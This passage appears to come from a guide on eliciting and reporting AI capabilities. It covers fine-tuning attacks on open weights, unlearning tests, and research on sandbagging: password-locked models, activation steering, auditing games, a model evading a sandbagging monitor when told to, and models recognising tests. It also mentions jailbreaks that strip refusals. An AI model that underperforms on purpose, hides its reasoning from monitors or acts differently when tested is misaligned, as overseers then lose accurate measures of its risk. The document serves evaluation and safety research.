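OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered before the release. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach that level even after extensive fine-tuning. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI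 released the weights, and Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision.

The comparison with other open models was uneven because the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion that the release added little. But the study underestimates what an attacker could do with the other models.

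The conclusion about the High threshold is harder to defend, because it holds only if the fine-tuning came close to the maximum. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolding simple. For instance, the training sets had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The margin in biology was also fairly thin. The fine-tuned model roughly matched o3 on the external tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

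OpenAI didn't fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third risk it tracked. It argues the ordinary training already covered many software and research tasks, so the elicitation gap was probably small. That's plausible given the cybersecurity result, but OpenAI didn't test it the same way.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in comparing a release with existing open models. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the series moves towards dangerous levels. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

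### Has unlearning removed the knowledge?

A developer could use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model's weights instead of relying on refusals. If the knowledge were removed, stronger elicitation could not recover it. But a low score after unlearning is ambiguous, like any other low score, because the model may still have the knowledge and only be less likely to use it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of what the weights reveal. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should not differ in any predictable way from those the model would have had if the other year had been correct. In mathematical terms,

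I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. They collect facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
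2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, a total of 628 multiple-choice questions.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

This design distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it, as does fine-tuning a model on one author's novels and testing it on another's. A model can't infer the year of one event from the year of another, so the retraining data can't supply the answers to the test questions.

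The retraining test only works if the facts are independent of each other, and Deeb and Roger included a negative control for this. They invented names and birth years, then ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on the test questions reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Part of this small excess may be luck, since they report the best result from several training settings.

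Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. They tested knowledge the model had acquired in pre-training, including questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was at least 88% for every method when the unlearning did little damage to the model's other abilities. Most of the knowledge had therefore been hidden rather than removed.

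The recovery rate slightly overstates how much the model recovered because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model gets 70% of the questions right after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 62%. If we subtract the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies, the model has recovered about 81% of the original model's lead over guessing. A model that only guessed would still have a recovery rate of about 36%.

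The result was different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before applying the unlearning methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Facts learned in recent fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pre-training. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it would work on the hazardous knowledge that developers care about.

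Deeb and Roger also tried to make the test fail. They built a model that hid some birthdays but still gave others, and its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%. Retraining brought it back to 83%. Retraining also recovered knowledge from a model that other researchers designed to resist fine-tuning, although this required a wider search for good training settings.

If retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts doesn't bring back the rest, the knowledge may still be there, because the unlearning method could have hidden each fact in a different part of the model. The test is also limited to facts, since a skill such as programming can't be divided into independent pieces. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from the hazardous-knowledge benchmark for this reason.

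Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. OpenAI filtered some of it out for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology. Halving the data seems to have had little effect, but this is weak evidence about the effect of removing the material completely.

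### Elicitation in recent system cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Recent system cards show that it isn't always obvious which system a tester is measuring. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

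The safeguards can change a score considerably. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators found that Fable 5, an earlier version, refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long computer-based work. It passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log. The evaluators therefore reported one set of results for the tasks Fable completed alone and another that included the weaker model's work. The first set isn't a fair sample of what Fable can do, since the safeguards determined which tasks were in it.

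Anthropic later published a direct comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The cybersecurity safeguards had intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A score for Fable may therefore understate what the underlying model can do.

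Anthropic also tests versions that the public can't use. It ran coding and computer-use tests on Opus 5.5 without the finished product's additional safeguards. To measure how well the model could run an influence campaign, it used a helpful-only variant, which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

In its biology evaluation, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.2 to teams of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Most participants thought that without the model they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

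Having skilled people work with a model is fairly strong elicitation, because they can often get better results from it than an automated test can. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's capability, so better software might have raised the scores. Anthropic also found that the model often misjudged how novel an idea was, and better tools would be less likely to fix that.

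Outside evaluators face the same limits and have less time. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR (2026) concluded that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. Stronger elicitation wouldn't have established that limit, because METR needed harder tasks.

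METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 and its reasoning for ten business days and ran only a few tests of its own. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again combined its own testing with information from the company. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Information from inside a company can reveal abilities that a short test would miss, but relying on it makes the outside evaluation less independent.

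OpenAI reached the opposite finding for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, "with the right tools and access". This condition ties the claim to a level of elicitation rather than to a plain prompt. Because the model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI didn't need to show that its elicitation was close to the maximum. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers at first.

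Google DeepMind's November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro uses thresholds that apply to a model without mitigations. Testing only the finished product would therefore not be enough to show that a model is below the thresholds. The company also runs early-warning evaluations and says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Acting early allows for an elicitation gap smaller than the distance between the warning and the threshold.

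These results don't show which company elicits its models most thoroughly, because expert teams, helpful-only variants and a few days of outside testing give different kinds of evidence, and the companies also define their thresholds differently.

### Does maximal elicitation exaggerate the risk?

Very few people could repeat what Wallace and colleagues did, because they had OpenAI's training system, a large computing budget and biology datasets that, they note, took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. Yet the High threshold in biology concerns help for novices. A score from a model trained this way may therefore be weak evidence of what an ordinary person could do with the released version.

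This is less of a problem when the aim is to rule out a danger. If a model stays below the threshold after a well-funded expert effort, weaker attackers are unlikely to get it any higher. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss, and a test limited to what novices can do would have been weaker evidence for it.

Novices can also use models that other people have modified. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The person who removes the refusals needs some skill, but everyone else only has to download the result. The same could happen with a model fine-tuned for a hazardous field. Because nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to consider cheaper and better methods that may appear years later.

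The objection is much stronger when a model crosses a threshold only after expensive fine-tuning. If the weights are on the developer's servers and users can't fine-tune them, that result mostly describes what might happen after a theft. It may justify better security for the weights, but it isn't a good reason to restrict what ordinary users can ask. Such restrictions also make a model less useful, as Fable 5.1's lower score on harmless command-line tasks shows. A developer can distinguish the risk from theft from the risk from ordinary users only if it has results from several levels of elicitation and knows roughly what each would cost an attacker.

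Some of the exaggeration comes from the tests, not the elicitation. Most of OpenAI's biology tests consist of written questions about steps such as troubleshooting a protocol, and someone who gets good answers from the model may still fail in a laboratory. Weaker elicitation would correct for this poorly, because it lowers the score by an unknown amount unrelated to laboratory work. Trials in which people attempt realistic tasks with and without the model would address the problem directly.

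## Models that underperform on purpose

A low score on a capability test may mean that the tester used weak elicitation. It may also mean that the model is sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming.

Either the developer or the model itself can be responsible for deliberate underperformance. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge, if it can recognise a test and has some reason to score low.

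Sandbagging is one of four common causes of a low score, and they call for different responses.

| Cause | What happens | What usually raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines the task, usually openly | Testing a version trained to comply |
| Weak elicitation | The model tries, but poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts hold it back | Better prompts, better tools or more attempts |
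| Inability | The model tries but lacks the skill | Training that teaches the skill |
| Sandbagging | The model has the skill but performs worse than it could | Anything that stops the model from withholding |

Refusals are the easiest to correct for because testers can see them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 63.33% on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%, which is a cautious upper estimate. Testers can't make the same correction for sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

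### Why a bigger sample doesn't help

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of the questions on a test but withholds half of those answers. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50% with 100 questions, and from about 39% to 41% with 10,000. Adding questions makes the estimate more precise, but it remains half the model's real ability.

In general, if a model knows a share *a* of the answers and withholds a share *w* of those, the test measures

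expected score = a × (1 − w)

Asking more questions reduces the random error in this product, but it can't separate *a* from *w*. An honest model that knows 40% of the answers would get the same score.

Repeated attempts help only if the withholding is inconsistent. If a model can always solve a task but withholds the solution at random in 90% of attempts, it has an 88% chance of revealing the solution at least once in 20 attempts. If it withholds the solution every time, more attempts won't help. The earlier calculation that 3,000 straight failures imply a success rate below about 0.1% holds only for the test conditions. It doesn't apply after release if the model behaves differently then.

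### Password-locked models

To test how well a method exposes sandbagging, researchers need models they know are sandbagging. They therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a problem behaviour. The usual kind is a password-locked model, which performs well only if its prompt contains a particular password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model still has the skill.

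Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. In programming, for example, a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters imitated Pythia 1B. The researchers then tried to restore the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password. Their main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark.

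On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Recovering performance on the multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

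Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject the researchers hadn't locked were not very effective, so a tester can't rely on harmless examples from another field to unlock a hazardous skill.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, performance often stayed far below what the password produced. This is a problem for testing skills beyond those of human experts, since nobody can write good demonstrations of them. Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, worked well for programming but less well for mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

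These locks may be unusually easy to remove because Greenblatt and colleagues added them after pre-training. In a toy experiment with very small models, locks present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to remove. The researchers also warn that naturally occurring hidden abilities could depend on context in more complicated ways than a password.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

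*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several elicitation methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which are harder to elicit capabilities from. Circuit breaking is further training that disrupts a model's internal representations, in this case whenever the password is missing. One of the elicitation methods was activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

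According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden capabilities, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked for code generation, so they recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then showed that whether steering failed depended on the steering method. Ordinary steering shifts a model's internal activity by a fixed amount in some direction. They instead measured the activity along that direction when the model answered honestly, then set the locked model's activity to that value. This recovered 99% and 94% of the gap between locked and honest performance on two Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

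The likely reason is that the lock works like a switch. In one small model, accuracy stayed low until the researchers had moved the value about 60% of the way to its honest level, and then rose sharply. A tester who moved the value less would have seen almost no effect and might have concluded that the model had no hidden ability.

### Recovering the skill without changing the weights

The same three researchers tested a simpler version in August 2026. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 sandbagging models from three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity on 40 questions, under both honest and sandbagging conditions, and took the average difference as the direction to edit. They then changed the locked model's activity at a single layer and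 calculated

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

The edit recovered at least 70% of the gap in 28 of the 33 models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96%. The edit failed on all 15 circuit-broken models. A second method fully restored those models by replaying the internal activity that the password produces, but this is mathematically equivalent to putting the password in the prompt.

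Le and colleagues recovered at least 94% of the gap in 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters, so size alone may not prevent the method from working on larger models. However, most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions. The method worked on code generation for three models specialised in programming but was unreliable for a general reasoning model.

A bigger obstacle is that the method needs examples of the model answering honestly. An auditor who could get honest answers to the hazardous questions wouldn't need the method. The method could still help if the model also sandbags on harmless questions and the auditor can get honest answers to those. Le and colleagues found that a direction measured on school science questions also recovered withheld hazardous knowledge. But directions didn't transfer between ways of inducing sandbagging, and nobody has shown how to find the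 right one in a large commercial model whose reason for sandbagging is unknown.

### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew from the start that the model was locked. An auditor also has to avoid flagging models that are not sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute with collaborators from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

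A red team of three or four people built ten models, five for a trial game and five for a harder final game. A blue team of the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had trained them. Each game had two sandbaggers and three benign models. A sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points better on some task when given its password. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits to confuse the blue team.

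The blue team did fairly well in the trial game. It caught one sandbagger by reading the models' answers and became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting. It accused none of the benign models.

In the final game, the blue team spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, then 80 more with training allowed. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model.

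| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on security challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before training and two afterwards. It would have got three right by calling every model benign. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning thresholds, so those probabilities are a poor guide to its real confidence.

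Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Reading transcripts also led to false accusations. Yew was a copy of the small model that the blue team had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a bigger model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

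Prompting was no better, because some benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Deception probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, were more promising. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the blue team didn't rely on them.

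After the game, the researchers added random noise to the models' weights. This improved scores slightly more on tasks where a model was sandbagging, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger.

### One demonstration, and its false positives

The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on one correct demonstration of the task under test. This fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers in the final game. The blue team used it to catch Cedar but ran out of time to try it on Oak's security challenges. The researchers later found that it worked there too. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which sandbagged more selectively. Training the models not to refuse helped with neither.

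But the same training improved some benign models. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, and the trusted reference model gained ten on some reasoning tasks. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstration.

The size of the gain could be misleading even for a real sandbagger. Fine-tuning improved Oak's score on the security challenges by about 35 points, although its password improved the score by only 13. Part of the excess may come from the team keeping whichever stage of the fine-tuning gave the biggest improvement on the evaluation, since the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

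Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbaggers may be harder to unlock than password-locked models, especially if they adapt to the tester's attempts. They also say that ten models and a single blue team are too few to support any statistical guarantee. Two successes out of two in the final game are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22% (a one-sided 95% limit). The two sandbaggers in that game were also versions of the same Llama model.

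They recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tasks under test to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This makes sense for a safety evaluation, where false positives matter less because the aim is to find out what the model can do.

### When training may not be enough

Fine-tuning is harder when nobody can provide good demonstrations or check the answers reliably. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd and colleagues (2026) used weaker models to supervise sandbagging models. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's imperfect demonstrations stopped the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then raised performance further. According to The Decoder's article *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, the combination recovered 88–99% of full performance even with a very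 weak supervisor.

This worked only if the model couldn't tell training from deployment. Otherwise, it could perform well in training and then go back to sandbagging. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) also found that models can be trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly restored their abilities.

### Do released models sandbag?

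Much of the evidence that models can sandbag comes from experiments in which researchers told them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI scheming, points out that the paper that coined the term used a system prompt telling the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The review also describes a less direct experiment, in which a model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without this information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is better evidence of strategic behaviour, but the researchers had still created the incentive.

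OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to sandbag when instructed. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, an instruction to sandbag lowered the model's accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then used another AI system as a monitor to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which the model had sandbagged. For the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor caught nearly 100%. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

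This makes the absence of reported cases less reassuring, though it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra sandbags without instructions. For instance, Anthropic states that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch sandbagging.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had three days to test GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

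How often a model shows awareness of being evaluated varies with the test. When OpenAI replayed ordinary coding tasks from its staff, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases. Measured rates count only awareness that the model writes down, and Transformer, an AI news site, notes that the true rate may be higher because GPT-6 Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

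In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this had affected its behaviour only modestly. Anthropic had earlier withheld the full results of one set of behavioural tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had often recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behaviour in real situations.

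A model that can recognise a test can behave differently when nobody is testing it, though it may still do its best on the test, or even try harder.

### Does a higher score after fine-tuning prove sandbagging?

The auditing games show why a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was underperforming on purpose. Fine-tuning can raise an honest model's score by teaching it the answer format, giving it a solution it can repeat, or making up for a poor prompt. It can also remove refusals, as it did with gpt-oss.

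How strongly a gain suggests sandbagging depends on how often honest models show one as large. Suppose that 5% of the models an auditor tests are sandbagging, and that fine-tuning raises the score by ten points or more for 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models. Among 1,000 models, about 48 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would show such a gain. Only about one in five of the models with a large gain would be sandbagging. (These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.)

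A rise in a model's score after training is stronger evidence that the model was underperforming if the same training raises the scores of similar honest models much less. Auditors can also help rule out other explanations by using very few demonstrations, testing on new questions and deciding in advance when to stop training. The best evidence would be a condition that reliably switches the skill on and off without giving the model any help with the task. Even this wouldn't show whether the developer, an accident of training or the model's own strategy caused the underperformance.

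### What a clean result rules out

If better prompts, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations all fail to raise a model's score, that is evidence against sandbagging only to the extent that these methods would have exposed it. Prompting and training against refusals both failed on Cedar, so seeing no increase from those two methods would have been very weak evidence against sandbagging.

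Several methods are more convincing than one only if they fail in different cases. If three methods each miss 30% of sandbaggers and their failures are independent, all three together miss only 2.7% (0.3³), but if they all miss the same sandbaggers, the combined miss rate is still 30%. Auditors can estimate the combined rate by running all the methods on the same model organisms, though the estimate may be too low if real sandbaggers are harder to unlock.

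If fine-tuning on good demonstrations restores performance in a varied set of locked models but doesn't raise the score of the model under test, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the tested model isn't hiding the skill behind a similar lock. The model might still perform well only when it recognises training, or have a skill that the demonstrations didn't cover. The conclusion is weakest for open-ended work such as scientific research, where good demonstrations are hard to produce and a mediocre answer is hard to tell from a model's best effort.

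## How to report an extraction or elicitation result

A tester who publishes an extraction rate or a capability score should disclose the ten items in the table, each of which prevents a particular misreading.

| What to disclose | Details to include | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and access | Exact release, provider, active safeguards, and whether the tester had the weights | Taking a result for a filtered product as a result for the weights |
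| Decoding settings | Greedy or sampled, temperature, cut-offs, reasoning effort, token limit | Mistaking a change of settings for a change in the model |
| Prompt source | Where the prompts came from and how much of the target or solution they contained | Crediting the model with text or hints that the tester supplied |
| Query budget | Attempts per target, and whether they were independent | Reading "extracted within 1,000 attempts" as a chance per attempt |
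| Match or success rule | Minimum length and allowed edits, or how a grader recognised a solved task | Taking scattered fragments for long copies, or partial solutions for full ones |
| Controls | The same procedure on comparable text the model can't have seen | Counting good guesses as memorization |
| Fine-tuning data | Source, size and any overlap with the targets, or a statement that there was no fine-tuning | Mistaking something the tester taught for something the model already had |
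| Choice of targets | Random sample, famous books, repeated passages, hardest tasks | Applying a rate for famous books to all the training data |
| Cost | Money, computing time and expert hours, including failed attempts | Assuming that an ordinary user could do the same |
| Selection of results | Average of all runs or the best one, and how many settings the tester discarded | Taking the best run for a typical one |

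A model's name doesn't fully identify the system under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights. Outputs can also vary at temperature zero because of how a provider groups requests.

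The success rule can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test in which each question had one correct option. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that the test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been unable to separate them.

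Discarded settings matter because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, whatever the prompt. A tester who tries 20 prompts and reports the highest score will report about 39% on average. The International Network therefore recommends using one set of tasks to choose the settings and another to measure the final score. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

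On a small test, this split leaves few tasks for the final measurement. If 25 of 100 tasks remain and the model solves about half of them, the 95% interval extends roughly 20 percentage points either way. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few tasks may do better to tune on a smaller share of them.

### Why a curve is better than one number

Suppose model A always solves the same 30% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, A scores 30% and B scores 10%. With four attempts, B scores 34%, and with ten it scores 65%, while A still scores 30%. A tester who reports results for only one number of attempts can make either model look much more capable than the other.

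Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts shows both results. If the curve is still rising when the tester stops, more attempts would probably have raised the score. If it is flat, more attempts of the same kind would probably add little, though a different method might still raise the score.

The tester doesn't need a separate experiment for each budget. If a model succeeds in c of n independent runs on a task, an unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

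1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in 20 runs, for example, the estimate for five attempts is 44.7%. Averaging these estimates over all the tasks gives one point on the curve. The formula works only up to k = n, so the rest of the curve has to come from a fitted model, and the tester should mark it as an extrapolation.

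Plotting results against cost instead of the number of attempts makes different methods easier to compare. If fine-tuning costs $300 and each sampled output costs one cent, fine-tuning is worth the money only if it improves the result more than 30,000 extra samples would.

### Wording the claim

A defensible sentence describes what happened under a named procedure and does not overstate the result as a general property of the model. The two examples below use results from earlier sections.

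| Result | Overstated | Defensible |
|---|---|---|
| High: *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "Claude has memorized 96% of the books it trained on." | "In one reported run, a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The run started from the book's opening and cost about $120." |
| Low: Google's audit of VaultGemma | "VaultGemma doesn't memorize its training data." | "Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and detected no memorization in the 50 tokens that followed." |

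The overstated sentence about VaultGemma is false, as the retest on frequently repeated passages showed.

Reporting strong and weak measures separately also helps. The abstract of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gives the coverage figures and the longest passages in the same sentence. Cooper argues that this makes the strong evidence for the long passages seem to support the coverage figures too. Cooper published the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing the paper in copyright lawsuits, so unclear wording can have consequences outside research.

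### Intervals for rates

A rate measured on a sample of passages has random error, so the tester should report a confidence interval with it. In the greedy test of OLMo 2 32B, the model reproduced the 50-token suffixes of 37 out of 5,000 Wikipedia passages, or 0.74%. Cooper and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated from the exact binomial distribution and work well for rare events. For the OLMo result, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.0%.

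The calculation assumes that the passages are independent, but passages from the same book usually aren't. If a model has memorized one page of a novel, it has probably memorized others. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passages per book and ρ is the correlation between passages from the same book. Suppose a researcher tests 50 passages from each of 20 books and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 10.8, so the 1,000 passages are only as informative as about 93 independent ones. If the extraction rate is 10%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 2.

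Researchers who don't know ρ can resample whole books at random, recalculate the rate each time and see how much it varies. The same problem affects capability tests that contain several variants of one task, or several runs of each task. Extra runs give a better estimate of how well the model does on those tasks, but researchers need more tasks to better estimate how well it would do on others.

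A statistical model can separate these sources of variation. NIST, the US standards agency, analysed 22 AI models on three popular benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each task's difficulty as well as each AI model's accuracy. It found that the mixed models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

None of these intervals accounts for errors in the procedure itself. If the prompts are weak, a narrow interval means only that the rate is precise for those prompts.

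### What zero successes can show

If a model never succeeds in n independent attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which n straight failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is 0.99%. A true rate of about 1% is therefore still possible, and at that rate someone who can make 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 1.2%, so testers should say which one they used.

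The attempts have to be independent for this to work. Repeating a greedy test 300 times mostly produces the same output, so it counts as one attempt. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks are also not equivalent to 300 independent attempts, because the model may always solve some kinds of task and never solve others. If the model solves none of 30 randomly chosen tasks, it could still solve up to 9.5% of similar tasks every time.

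An upper limit on a model's success rate applies only to the procedure the tester used, so "The model can't do this task" is an overstatement. A defensible version is "The model failed in all 300 independent attempts with this prompt and these tools, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate under those conditions is 1%." The rate could be much higher with a better prompt, after fine-tuning, or if the model stopped sandbagging.

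### Sample report: memorized text

*Lark-1 Chat is an invented model, and all the numbers in this sample are invented.*

The testers had the weights of Lark-1 Chat 1.2 and ran the model without an output filter. They drew 2,000 passages of 100 tokens at random from 200 novels in the training data, ten from each novel. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage. A passage counted as reproduced if at least one output was within five token edits of the last 50. The controls were 2,000 passages from 200 novels written after the training data ended.

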